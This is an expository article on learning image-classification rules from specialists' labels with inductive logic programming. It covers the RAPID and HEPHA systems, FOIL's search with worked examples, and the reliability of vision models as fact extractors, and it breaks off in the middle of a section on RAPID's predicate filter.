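# Learning image classification rules from specialists' labels with inductive logic programming

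## Specialists' labels, logical rules and what the method promises

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that finds logical rules from labelled examples. For images, a vision model first turns each picture into named facts, such as which objects it contains, how large they are and which of them touch. The ILP program then searches for if-then rules over those facts that reproduce the labels a person gave. The method's designers intend the labels to come from a specialist, such as an ophthalmologist, a pathologist or an ornithologist, who knows the pictures well and doesn't need to know how to program.

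Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and one sign of it shows in a colour photograph of the back of the eye. The nerve leaves the eye at a pale round area, the optic disc. In the middle of the disc is a hollow, the cup, which tends to grow as the disease advances. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes RAPID, a system that can learn from a few such photographs that an eye specialist has labelled "glaucoma" or "normal". A vision model outlines the disc and the cup, a program measures them, and the learner compares the measurements with the labels. After some rounds of learning and correction, RAPID arrived at the rule that an eye has glaucoma if its cup-to-disc ratio, measured by area, is above about 0.31. An eye specialist can read this rule and change the number if they disagree with it. However, no specialist took part in the experiment;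 the labels came from existing collections of eye photographs, and a script stood in for the person who corrects the system.

### Scarce labels and unstated criteria

In the early 2020s the usual way to build an image classifier was to train a deep neural network on a large number of labelled pictures. For everyday subjects a company can buy the labels from crowd workers, but telling a diseased eye from a healthy one takes training, so the labels have to come from specialists, whose time is expensive. *HEPHA* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a successor to RAPID, gives the example of a deep-learning system for early glaucoma that took 4,316 eye images for pre-training and another 178 for fine-tuning, the second round of training on the task itself. Specialists are scarce in the research too. Wang and colleagues wrote their script because ophthalmologists and ornithologists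 were too expensive to recruit, and Zhou and colleagues tested HEPHA on 16 people, nine from computer or data science and none with experience of labelling images.

Decades ago, builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a professional's decisions using a large store of rules, tried asking specialists for their criteria and found that getting the knowledge out of people was the hard part. This difficulty is called the "Feigenbaum knowledge acquisition bottleneck", after the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrates it with pneumonia. A physician would struggle to write general rules for diagnosing the disease, yet can easily diagnose one patient and explain why that patient has it. The explanation is easier partly because it can leave things out. A general rule has to specify whether fever marks every type of pneumonia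 or only one, and whether it holds for all patients, while a doctor explaining one diagnosis can just mention the patient's high temperature.

Možina's research group saw the same thing in chess. They wanted a program to tell a "good" bishop from a "bad" one. It learned from labelled positions that good bishops have many squares to move to. The group then showed their chess expert a good bishop that could not move because a knight stood in its way, and asked why it was good. The expert answered that the knight could easily move off, so the group redefined mobility to count only pawns as obstacles. The expert had presumably always thought of mobility that way, but this emerged only when the group asked about a bishop that didn't fit the rule.

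*The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) applies the point to medical diagnosis, where symptoms also vary from one patient to the next, and treats it as established. The evidence is weaker than that, because Možina's position paper has no experiments of its own and draws on what the group saw in earlier projects. Still, the observation is plausible, and it explains the appeal of learning from labels. A label contains even less than an explanation, since the specialist gives the class without the reason. The program then proposes a reason, which the specialist judges instead of having to state a rule.

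### Facts, clauses and rules

Zhou and colleagues give a rule for recognising conference rooms in photographs of interiors. Four invented pictures show how its parts work.

| Picture | What the vision model finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| img1 | table, whiteboard | conference room |
| img2 | table, cabinet | kitchen |
| img3 | table, cabinet, person, microphone; the person overlaps the microphone | conference room |
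| img4 | bed, person | bedroom |

A *visual predicate* is a named property or relation that can be true or false of an image or its parts. `has_object` is one and `overlap` is another. A *fact* asserts a predicate of one particular image, as `has_object(img1, table)` does. With a variable X in place of img1, the same expression applies to any image. A *literal* is a predicate or its negation as it appears in a clause, and a *clause* is a set of literals, joined by "and", that suffices for a class:

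`has_object(X, table) ∧ ¬has_object(X, cabinet)`

The sign ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so the clause describes a picture with a table and no cabinet. It *covers* img1, meaning that it classifies img1 as a conference room. It doesn't cover img3, which has a cabinet. A second clause, for pictures in which a person and a microphone overlap, covers img3, and a third is for rooms with more than eight folding chairs. A *rule* is all the clauses for one class, joined by "or", and its *coverage* is the set of images that at least one of those clauses covers, here img1 and img3. In logic programming, a clause usually includes its conclusion, and "rule" often means a single clause.

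For the class "conference room", img1 and img3 are the *positive examples* and the other two are the *negative examples*. The roles change with the class, so img2 becomes a positive example when the program looks for a rule for kitchens.

*Background knowledge* is what the learner has before it sees any labels. It includes definitions as well as the facts about the four pictures. A definition might state, for instance, when two objects count as overlapping. Bruckert and colleagues discuss a case from colon cancer in which such a definition is important. A tumour that has grown past the muscle and into the fat belongs to a more critical class than one still inside the mucosa, the bowel's inner lining. The programmer therefore defines `touches`, and the learner can use the definition if it helps to separate the classes. A clause might then require that a region A of tumour touches a region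 B of fat. The rule is *relational* because its variables stand for parts of the image.

A learner that works from a table, with one row per image and one column per property, handles relations badly. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) note that representing even the simple relation "A plus B equals C" over n numbers takes n³ columns in a table but only one line in a logic program. A table would have worked just as well for the glaucoma rule, which only compares one measurement with a threshold.

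### The learning task

The learner receives background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative ones. It has to find a hypothesis H, meaning one or more clauses, that satisfies two conditions:

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (H is *complete*);
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (H is *consistent*).

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so if everything in B and H is true, e must be true. In the example, e is a statement such as `conference_room(img1)`. A hypothesis with the single literal "has a table" is complete because both conference rooms have a table, but inconsistent because the kitchen has one too. "A table and no cabinet" is consistent but incomplete. The two clauses together are complete and consistent. Real labels contain mistakes, so most ILP systems, as Cropper and Dumančić note, look instead for a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples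 as possible.

ILP also usually assumes that a statement is false if it is neither given as a fact nor provable from the rules. The table lists no cabinet in img1, so the learner assumes there is none. This is a problem for images, because the learner treats any object the vision model misses as absent.

A more basic difficulty is that more than one hypothesis can meet the two conditions. "Has a whiteboard or a microphone" fits the four pictures just as well as the rule above. Muggleton (1991) pointed out in *Inductive Logic Programming* that in the worst case infinitely many hypotheses fit, so a learner needs another basis for choosing one. It may take the most general hypothesis, the least general, or the one that compresses the examples most. With fewer labels, the result depends more on this preference. Readability should help here, at least in principle, because anyone who remembers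 that classrooms have whiteboards can reject the whiteboard-or-microphone rule without labelling another picture.

### Where ILP comes from

Around 1970, Gordon Plotkin laid the logical groundwork by working out how to order clauses by generality and how to generalise from particular cases. His main theoretical result was that, given background knowledge, two clauses may have no finite "least general generalisation", the most specific clause that covers both. This led Ehud Shapiro, in the 1980s, to search in the opposite direction, from general clauses to specific ones. Shapiro also built a program that could find the faulty clause in a logic program and replace it, which resembles the corrections that specialists make in RAPID and HEPHA. Both men built very inefficient learning systems and demonstrated them only on small problems. By 1990 Ross Quinlan had developed a much faster learner,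 FOIL, which RAPID and HEPHA still use in adapted form. Muggleton's 1991 paper gave the field its name, and the first international workshop took place in the same year.

The case for ILP drew on expert systems from the start. Muggleton's *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* had appeared in 1990, and the founding paper compares handwritten expert systems with ones that a program derived from examples. XCON, which configured VAX computers, had about 8,000 handwritten rules and needed 30 person-years of maintenance a year. BMT, which configured fire-protection equipment for buildings, had 30,000 rules derived from examples and needed two person-years. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ. BMT was also built with a program that learned decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests on fixed properties. Muggleton objected that such programs could neither express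 relations nor use background knowledge, and proposed ILP to remedy this. A few years later, Muggleton and De Raedt still listed knowledge acquisition among the main applications, alongside scientific discovery.

Much of the early work aimed to synthesize whole computer programs from examples, which proved much harder than classification. In *ILP turns 20*, Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues (2011) describe a gradual shift towards classification rules, the kind that image labelling needs. They also say that a key goal of the field is to produce explanations people can understand, and they consider it usually straightforward to turn a logic program into sentences that a specialist can follow.

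### Three promises and how to test them

In both RAPID and HEPHA, the specialist labels a handful of images, a vision model turns all the images into facts, and the learner finds a rule for each class. The system labels the remaining images with these rules and picks out a few for the specialist to check. The specialist corrects wrong labels or edits the rules directly, and the learner runs again. HEPHA keeps RAPID's learning algorithm and adds a screen where people edit rules by dragging blocks, because RAPID had no interface specialists could comfortably use.

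Zhou and colleagues claim that such rules are "inherently interpretable", that a rule can be inferred from as few as five images, and that users can find out why a label is wrong and correct it. A system could satisfy one of these claims and fail the others, so each needs to be defined precisely enough that an experiment could show it to be false.

A classifier is *inspectable* if a specialist can say from the model why it gave a label. Checking this requires showing a specialist the rule and a picture and asking which clause applied; printing the rule is not enough. Cropper and Dumančić hold that people read logic programs easily because logic resembles natural language. That is a reasonable expectation, but it still needs to be tested with specialists. They also mention Donald Michie's stricter standard from 1988, that a learned rule should measurably improve the performance of the person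 who receives it.

A classifier is *data-efficient* if it needs few labels to classify new images accurately. Five images may well be enough to infer some rule, as four were for the whiteboard rule, but that alone is little evidence that the rule will classify new images accurately. The number of labels also depends on whose are counted, since the vision model that outlines the disc and the cup had to learn from outlines that somebody drew. HEPHA also needs a separate set of labelled images, for example ten per class, to check its rules. With two classes, that would bring a specialist's total from five labelled images to twenty-five.

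A classifier is *correctable* if a change stated by the specialist alters the labels of the images concerned as intended and survives the next round of learning. An edit button alone does not guarantee that the change will last, because a learner that rebuilds its rules from the labels every time can bring back a literal that the specialist deleted. With an ordinary deep network, the specialist can relabel images and retrain, but cannot directly state a change such as "ignore the whiteboard".

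## Turning an image into logical facts

The learner receives only facts about the images, so a detail that the facts leave out cannot influence the rule. The *extractor*, the program that produces these facts, is usually a trained vision model, often with a short measuring program attached.

RAPID's glaucoma task shows the whole route from pixels to facts. The vision model that outlines the disc and the cup is a neural network called BEAL, and a measuring program counts the pixels inside each outline. Suppose that in one photograph the disc covers 20,000 pixels and the cup inside it 7,000. The area ratio is 7,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.35, and the learner receives two facts:

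```
acdr(eye1, a1)
area(a1, 0.35)
```

Here `acdr` links the photograph to its cup-to-disc ratio by area, and `area` gives the value. The rule that Wang and colleagues report adds the comparison `greater(N, 0.31)`, which holds for 0.35, so the rule classifies eye1 as glaucoma. The facts omit everything else in the photograph, including the blood vessels and the colour of the disc. A specialist used to thinking in diameters could easily misread the threshold, because if the cup and the disc were perfect circles, an area ratio of 0.31 would equal a diameter ratio of about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31).

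### Detectors, segmenters and attribute predictors

An *object detector* draws a box around each object it recognises and gives it a name and a confidence score. RAPID uses the DETR detector for road scenes, which can name only the classes it was trained on, such as trucks and pedestrians. RAPID uses another detector for photographs of chefs, farmers and teachers, with labels that include glasses, long hair and kitchens. Grounding DINO is more flexible because the user types in the names of the objects to look for. Zhou and colleagues used it for the everyday scenes in HEPHA's user study.

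A *segmenter* such as BEAL gives an outline instead of a box, so it works better when a rule depends on size. Zhou and colleagues recommend the Segment Anything Model for this purpose. The original version outlines almost any object but doesn't name it, so the names must come from another source.

An *attribute predictor* estimates a fixed set of attributes for the whole image. RAPID's bird task uses existing predictors for 112 attributes, which yield facts such as `has_wing_color(img9, gray)`. These facts don't refer to separate parts of the bird, so the rules learned from them are not relational.

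For rare attributes that no trained model can detect, Wang and colleagues suggest older handcrafted methods such as SIFT, which finds distinctive points in an image. They don't expect to need these methods often, since public models already recognise many objects, shapes and colours. They don't discuss the drawback that a rule built on SIFT points would be hard to read, because the points have no names that a pathologist would recognise.

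Whatever the extractor, RAPID expresses its output with a small set of basic predicates, to which users can add their own:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `object(X, A)` | image X contains object A |
| `overlap(A, B)` | objects A and B overlap in the image |
| `color(A, Y)` | object A has colour Y |
| `num(A, N)` | the image contains N of object A |
| `area(A, N)` | object A has area N |
| `greater(N, α)` | N is greater than α |
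| `smaller(N, α)` | N is smaller than α |

The last two predicates only compare a count or a measurement with a constant α, which the learner chooses. One of RAPID's clauses for "highway" requires more than five trucks, expressed with three literals: `truck(X, A) ∧ num(A, N) ∧ greater(N, 5)`. HEPHA combines the count and the comparison in one predicate, such as `Num(folding_chair, more, 8)`, which is easier to read and edit. Its notation also names object types where a logician would use variables. `Overlap(person, microphone)` is true if some person overlaps some microphone, and a further literal about a person wearing glasses could be true of a different person in the image.

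### Computing a relation from regions

A detector finds objects individually, so a program has to work out the relations between them afterwards. Two bounding boxes overlap if both their horizontal and vertical ranges overlap, which takes a few comparisons to check. The test is crude because a box also contains background, and because two objects that overlap in a photograph may be far apart in reality.

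Medical images often need a finer relation. Schmid and Finzel (2020), in *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, extend an ILP system called Aleph so that medical experts can correct both its decisions and its explanations. In their tissue example, two areas touch if they share a boundary point and no interior point. With ∂A for the boundary of A and A° for its interior, the definition is:

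touches(A, B) if ∂A ∩ ∂B ≠ ∅ and A° ∩ B° = ∅

Take an invented scan in which a segmenter has found three rectangular regions, measured in pixels from the top left corner:

| Region | Tissue | Left to right | Top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | tumour | 10 to 40 | 10 to 30 |
| r2 | fat | 40 to 70 | 10 to 30 |
| r3 | muscle | 10 to 40 | 30 to 40 |

The tumour and the fat share the vertical edge at 40 and have no interior point in common, so they touch. The tumour also touches the muscle, along the horizontal edge at 30. The fat and the muscle meet only at one corner, but the definition asks for no more than one boundary point, so they touch as well. The scan's facts are:

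```
contains(scan1, r1)    tumour(r1)
contains(scan1, r2)    fat(r2)
contains(scan1, r3)    muscle(r3)
touches(r1, r2)
touches(r1, r3)
touches(r2, r3)
```

A clause for tumours that have reached the fat might be `contains(X, A) ∧ tumour(A) ∧ contains(X, B) ∧ fat(B) ∧ touches(A, B)`. It covers this scan when A is r1 and B is r2. Touching is symmetric, so the programmer would also add a definition that derives `touches(r2, r1)` from `touches(r1, r2)`.

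This definition requires exact outlines, which segmentation rarely produces. If the segmenter put the left edge of the fat at 41, there would be a one-pixel gap and the first `touches` fact would be lost. The fact would also be lost at 39, because the interiors would overlap. A practical definition therefore needs some tolerance, such as counting two regions as touching when their edges are within a few pixels of each other. Choosing the tolerance is as much a medical decision as a technical one, because the class of the tumour depends on it.

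### An early system for blood vessels

Programs of this kind predate modern vision models. In *Learning to Classify X-Ray Images Using Relational Learning*, Sammut and Zrimec (1998) wanted to learn rules for telling apart the brain's arteries in X-ray angiograms. They expected to have few examples because fully interpreted and labelled X-rays were hard to obtain.

Their extractor had no learned parts. It turned the grey image into black and white, thinned each vessel to a line one pixel wide, and traced the line, starting a new segment wherever it bent or branched. It then measured each segment's width and brightness in the grey image. One resulting fact, `segment(4, mb1, n, 40, 50, [6, 7])`, means that segment 4 of vessel mb1 runs north, has a diameter of 40 and a brightness of 50, and leads into segments 6 and 7.

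Facts like this aren't enough to express "the artery is widest where it is darkest", because that requires comparing all the segments. Sammut and Zrimec therefore let the background knowledge include any program written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. They wrote one that goes through the segments of a vessel and finds the largest value of a measurement. When run on mb1, this program adds the fact that segment 4 has the greatest diameter, tied with segments 1 and 2. A matching program for minimums adds the fact that segment 4 is the darkest. Further conditions stop the learner from making senseless comparisons, such as between a diameter and a brightness, or between segments of different vessels.

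The paper reports no learned rules or accuracy figures. The software was complete and tests on sample images had begun, but full-scale trials had not. The sentence about the widest and darkest segment describes a pattern that Sammut and Zrimec thought the program might discover, as well as another about the direction of the artery's last segment. Their work shows how to give a learner rich background knowledge, but not whether the learner would have used it well.

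### Who chooses the vocabulary

In every such system, somebody has to decide which measurements can appear in a rule. Sammut and Zrimec made that decision for theirs. RAPID's researchers designed its basic predicates, and they note that users can remove irrelevant ones and add their own. HEPHA's users are supposed to define the predicates from their knowledge of the subject and then import a vision model that can detect them. Specialists without programming experience would probably need help choosing and importing that model.

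The choice of facts limits which images a rule can separate. If two photographs have the same facts apart from the names of the images and their parts, every literal has the same truth value for both, so no rule can put them in different classes, however many labels the specialist adds. For example, a small bleed at the edge of the optic disc can be a sign of glaucoma, but RAPID's glaucoma vocabulary consists of diameters, areas and the cup-to-disc ratio. RAPID therefore has to give two eyes with the same measurements the same label, even if only one has a bleed and the specialist labels them differently.

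Background definitions can derive a ratio from two areas, or the largest segment from a list of segments, but they cannot recover a bleed that the extractor never recorded. Adding it requires a new predicate and a model that detects bleeds. A specialist may well be the first to notice the omission, when two images look different to them but have identical facts. HEPHA makes this easier by displaying the detected objects and outlines on top of each image.

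Each added predicate enlarges the search and, when there are few labels, increases the number of rules that fit them by accident, so including every possible predicate is not the safest choice.

### What the bird facts describe

A predicate may not record what its name suggests. The 112 bird attributes come from a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph was labelled by one crowd worker, who noted which of 312 attributes it showed. Later researchers reduced the list to 112 and used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attributes, whether or not the photograph showed them. The predictors in RAPID learned from these species-wide labels.

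In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The labels can differ because the bird's pose hides its legs, because males and females have different plumage, or because the crowd worker made a mistake. A predictor that matches the species-wide labels much more often than this must be relying on cues to the species, because the attribute itself is often not visible. When the researchers forced a model to judge each attribute from a small patch of the image, it often used the head as evidence about the wings, body and tail.

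This is awkward for a rule learner, because a fact such as `has_wing_color(img9, gray)` may really mean "this looks like a species that usually has grey wings". A specialist would read it as a statement about the wing, and might "correct" a rule that was working for other reasons. It also affects how to count labels. RAPID needed only a few dozen photographs to separate three bird species, but its predictors had already learned from thousands of photographs in the same collection, with labels that differ mainly by species. The crowd workers' notes for each photograph contain much less information about the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on these notes, the best one named the right species, out of 200, only 37.5% of the time.

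### Vision-language models as extractors

Training a predictor for every attribute takes a lot of effort, and recent work tries to avoid it with *vision-language models*, neural networks that connect images with text. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a robotics paper, defines each visual predicate as a question to such a model, such as whether a particular table has nothing on it. Adding a predicate therefore requires writing a sentence instead of labelling a set of images.

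Vision-language models can also propose the predicates. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a model takes a few labelled pictures and names objects, properties and actions that seem relevant. A search then looks for the program over those names that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. RAPID divides the work similarly, but someone has to write its predicates beforehand.

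A person should still read the list of attributes that a language model writes. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, looked through such lists for classifying bird photographs. They found "loud, rasping voice", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which the systems' filters had not removed. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a subtler problem with a collection of skin images. Correcting wrong attributes made a classifier more accurate when clinicians had annotated the attributes, but less accurate when an automatic method had.

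Debole and colleagues also measured how well three models detect attributes from a fixed list. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference "yes" labels that the model found.

| Model | Birds (precision / recall) | Faces (precision / recall) | Synthetic shapes (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
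| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Surprisingly, models that struggle with the colour of a cube do well on the napes and under-tails of birds. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic shapes look too unlike the models' training images. The bird scores probably also overstate the models' accuracy. The reference labels are the species-wide ones, and the question to LLaVA began by naming the species, so LLaVA could have answered from general knowledge about the bird without using the picture. In practice, an extractor would not be given the species, because the rule is supposed to identify it. Grounding DINO's score is also surprisingly high for a detector that reports only what each photograph shows, given the 82% agreement that Saralajew and colleagues found.

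Newer tests are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on the size, colour, length, shape and pattern of birds, cars and other subjects, and found their performance uneven. The models were relatively better at recognising how something looks than at identifying its exact category. This suits a method that uses them only to extract attributes and then applies a rule to determine the category.

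Skin attributes are also hard to identify. *DermAgent* (2026) compares systems by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on 100 images from each of two collections. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 54% on seven attributes visible through a dermatoscope, the magnifier dermatologists use, and 30% on 32 broader clinical attributes. The DermAgent system, which combines several specialised tools and checks their answers against each other, scored 65% and 33%.

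Vision-language models are also weak at counting and measuring, which `num` and `area` depend on. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma et al., 2026) tested 18 open models. On pictures with two to ten animals, the best model gave the exact number 41.7% of the time, less than half its accuracy with everyday objects. When asked for the size of a body part, 15 of the 18 did no better than a method that gives the same number for every image. The study gave each model one attempt and no room to reason step by step, and it didn't include the leading commercial models, which may do considerably better. For now, a segmenter and a program that counts pixels seem safer for producing a fact such as `area(a1, 0.35)`.

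### Cut-offs and probabilities

Most vision models return a score between 0 and 1, while a fact in RAPID or HEPHA is either present or absent, so a system must convert scores into facts, usually with a fixed cut-off. Suppose a detector gives a cabinet a score of 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the learner receives no cabinet fact and the clause "a table and no cabinet" covers the picture, but lowering the cut-off to 0.3 adds the fact and the clause no longer applies.

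Cut-offs can be surprisingly low. One system that Debole and colleagues tested accepts Grounding DINO's detections at a confidence of 0.15 or higher. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the objects in an image but also adds more that aren't there. Sammut and Zrimec found a similar trade-off when they lowered their black-and-white threshold, which revealed finer vessels but also more noise. The best setting also depends on how a rule uses the predicate. A high cut-off is the cautious choice for `has_object(X, cabinet)`, but a low one is more cautious for `¬has_object(X, cabinet)`, because the negated literal is then true only if the detector found hardly any sign of a cabinet.

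Models that answer in words need a similar convention. The robot system in *From Pixels to Predicates* lets its model answer "unknown" and treats this as "false". When LLaVA did not give a clear yes or no, Debole and colleagues recorded the attribute as absent. In both cases, a specialist who reads the facts cannot tell whether the model answered "no" or gave no clear answer.

The alternative is to keep the scores and treat them as probabilities. If a picture contains a table with probability 0.9 and a cabinet with probability 0.4, and the two are independent, then "a table and no cabinet" holds with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Because this is close to 0.5, the system can pass the picture to the specialist. But the specialist can no longer simply say that a clause applied. Independence is also doubtful, since a blurred photograph makes every detection less reliable. Saralajew and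 colleagues point out that a later stage of the model can also use small differences between scores to identify the class, even when the attribute itself doesn't reveal it. Rounding the scores to true or false doesn't fully prevent this for the birds, because the pattern of 112 true-or-false values can itself identify a species.

Probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 40% of the cabinets with a score of 0.4 really exist. Raw scores from vision-language models often aren't. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, improve these scores with a small number of human annotations. Their method places every image in a vision model's internal space, where similar images lie close together, and spreads the annotations from each annotated image to its neighbours. It reports more uncertainty for images with few annotated neighbours.

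With 340 annotated images, the calibration error on the bird attributes fell to 0.02, compared with 0.21 to 0.80 for three methods that relied on vision-language models alone. F1 rose to 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the vision model, compared with 0.79 for the best of those three methods. On photographs of skin lesions, F1 rose from 0.42 to about 0.67, although the "attributes" there were seven types of lesion, which are closer to diagnoses than to visible features. The annotations came from existing datasets, and for the birds they were again the 112 attributes. Even so, a specialist could realistically make a few hundred annotations per task, though that is far more than the handful of labels that RAPID and HEPHA need.

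## Learning rules from labelled images

Once an extractor has turned the images into facts and a specialist has labelled some of the images, the learner searches for clauses that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. RAPID and HEPHA both do this with an adapted version of FOIL, the First-Order Inductive Learner, which Quinlan (1990) described in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. FOIL builds a rule clause by clause, as Michalski's earlier rule learner AQ did, and chooses the literals for each clause with a measure adapted from earlier work on decision trees.

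### FOIL's two loops

FOIL learns the rule for one class at a time, using one loop inside another:

1. The outer loop starts a new clause, which has no literals yet and therefore covers every image.
2. The inner loop scores every literal that could join the clause and adds the one with the highest score. It drops the images that don't satisfy this literal, then repeats the step until the clause covers no negative examples.
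3. The outer loop adds the finished clause to the rule and sets aside the positive examples that the clause covers. If any positive examples remain, it returns to step 1 and brings back all the negative examples.

Each clause only has to account for some of the positive examples, so a class can have several typical appearances. But every clause must exclude all the negative examples, because one faulty clause is enough to put an image in the wrong class.

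The clause-by-clause approach had an early success with plant diseases, which Mooney's *Rule Learning* presents to students with some scepticism. In 1980 Michalski used AQ to learn rules for 15 soybean diseases from 290 example cases. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of the test cases, against 71.8% for rules drawn from 45 hours of interviews with specialists. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the interview-based rules had no explicit "or" and Michalski had chosen the 290 cases for their variety. Still, it supports the idea that specialists' labels can convey more of their knowledge than the rules they state.

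A good literal keeps many positive examples and removes many negative ones. FOIL measures this with the *gain*:

gain = p′ × [log₂(p′ / (p′ + n′)) − log₂(p / (p + n))]

Here p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples the clause covers before the learner adds the literal, and p′ and n′ are the numbers afterwards. The logarithms measure information. If half the images a clause covers are positive, it takes one bit to signal that a particular image is positive, and if all of them are, it takes none. The square brackets contain the number of bits saved per positive example. The formula multiplies this by the number of positive examples that remain, so a literal that excludes every negative example but keeps only one positive example gets a low score.

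### Ten rooms

Suppose a specialist has labelled five conference rooms and five other rooms, and the detector looks for only four kinds of object.

| Images | Label | Table | Person | Microphone | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | conference room | yes | yes | yes | no |
| c2, c3, c4 | conference room | yes | yes | no | no |
| c5 | conference room | no | yes | yes | no |
| k1 | other | yes | yes | no | yes |
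| k2 | other | no | yes | no | yes |
| b1, b2 | other | no | yes | no | no |
| b3 | other | no | no | no | no |

At the start, half the images are positive, so log₂(p / (p + n)) is −1. Four literals have a gain above zero:

| Literal | Positives kept | Negatives kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 4 | 1 | 4 × (log₂ 0.8 + 1) = 2.71 |
| microphone | 2 | 0 | 2 × (log₂ 1 + 1) = 2.00 |
| no cabinet | 5 | 3 | 5 × (log₂ 0.625 + 1) = 1.61 |
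| person | 5 | 4 | 5 × (log₂ 0.556 + 1) = 0.76 |

FOIL chooses "table", even though "microphone" covers no negative examples, because "table" keeps twice as many conference rooms. The clause now covers c1 to c4 and one kitchen, k1. Adding "no cabinet" removes the kitchen and keeps all four conference rooms, for a gain of 4 × (log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.8) = 1.29. Adding "microphone" instead would gain only 0.32, because it would keep only c1. With "no cabinet" added, the clause covers no negative examples, so it is finished.

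That leaves c5, which has no table. The outer loop starts again with this one positive example and all five negative ones. "Microphone" covers c5 and none of the others, and its gain of log₂ 6 = 2.58 is by far the highest. It forms the second clause by itself, and the final rule is:

```
conference_room(X) ←
    (has_object(X, table) ∧ ¬has_object(X, cabinet))
    ∨ has_object(X, microphone)
```

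The rule fits all ten labels, but its second clause would also label a recording studio as a conference room. The clause in HEPHA's example rule is stricter because it requires a person to overlap the microphone. FOIL did not add a condition about a person because the microphone alone excluded every negative example.

Quinlan found the same tendency with a classic problem in which a program learns what an arch is from four structures made of blocks. FOIL learned that one upright stands to the left of the other, that the two don't touch, and that the left one supports the top piece. It didn't learn that the right upright must also support the top piece, because no negative example failed in only that respect. A negative example that fails in only one respect is called a *near miss*. A specialist can supply near misses, for instance by labelling a recording studio.

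### Ties between literals

The gain is a statistical measure, so it becomes less informative as the number of labels falls. RAPID starts with three labelled images. If one is positive and two are negative, every literal that is true of only the positive image has the same gain, log₂ 3 = 1.58. A detector may find a dozen objects that appear only in that image, and the gain cannot rank them.

Quinlan acknowledged this weakness. FOIL used 4,761 examples to learn how to reverse a list, while Ehud Shapiro's earlier program needed only 13 because it could query a person. Quinlan thought FOIL probably couldn't learn such definitions from so few examples. This is a concern for a method meant to learn from a handful of images, though a lesser one because image rules are usually much shorter than list programs. RAPID and HEPHA also keep collecting labels and corrections, so they don't depend on the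 first rule they learn. In RAPID's bird task, the first rule for the orange-crowned warbler was "yellow underparts", which describes the Nashville warbler, another of the three species, at least as well.

### Constants and thresholds

RAPID changes FOIL so that the learner accepts clauses that the specialist requires or forbids, and can use numeric thresholds and constants, such as `gray` in `has_wing_color(X, gray)`. Wang and colleagues present constants as an extension of the original FOIL, which is correct for the 1990 version, but *Induction of Logic Programs* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) describes a later version that already has both constants and thresholds.

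A learner can find a threshold by sorting the measurements and trying a cut between each pair of neighbours. Take six invented eyes:

| Label | Cup-to-disc ratios by area |
|---|---|
| normal | 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 |
| glaucoma | 0.33, 0.42, 0.55 |

Any cut between 0.29 and 0.33 separates the classes perfectly and has a gain of 3.00. Moving the cut up past 0.33 misses an eye with glaucoma and lowers the gain to 2.00, while moving it down past 0.29 wrongly includes a normal eye and lowers the gain to 1.75. The learner might choose the midpoint of the range, 0.31. If the specialist then labelled a normal eye with a ratio of 0.32, the midpoint would move to 0.325.

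The threshold therefore depends on the few labelled eyes that lie closest to it. In RAPID's glaucoma task, it changed from round to round as new labels came in. Wang and colleagues report an unrounded value of 0.3089, but the last two digits almost certainly have no medical meaning.

Thresholds also expose a flaw in FOIL's greedy search, which Quinlan calls the system's "most glaring weakness". In RAPID's glaucoma clause, the first two literals, `acdr(X, A)` and `area(A, N)`, only fetch the measurement that `greater(N, 0.31)` tests. Both are true of every eye, so each has a gain of zero. A literal that fetched a useless number, such as the diameter of the disc, would have the same gain. Only the comparison separates the classes, but the learner can't make it until it has fetched the right measurement. In a small example of this problem from Quinlan, three literals have the same gain, but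 only one leads to a correct clause. If FOIL picks the wrong one, the search fails, because the program never reverses a choice.

To address this problem, the later FOIL adds every literal that fetches exactly one value per positive example and at most one per negative example, even if the literal has no gain, so that all these measurements can be compared. It also records points where two literals scored almost equally, and returns to one of those points if it can't complete the clause. HEPHA's notation avoids the problem for counts, because `Num` fetches and compares the number in a single literal. Wang and colleagues don't explain how RAPID gets past the first two literals of the glaucoma clause. Presumably the learner treats all three literals as one test.

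### RAPID's filter and its preference for objects

Constants multiply the number of possible literals. `has_wing_color` alone yields one for every colour. RAPID therefore discards some predicates before the search begins, using a score adapted from text search, where a word counts for more if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others:

significance = (share of positive examples with the predicate) × ln(number of examples / number of examples with the predicate)

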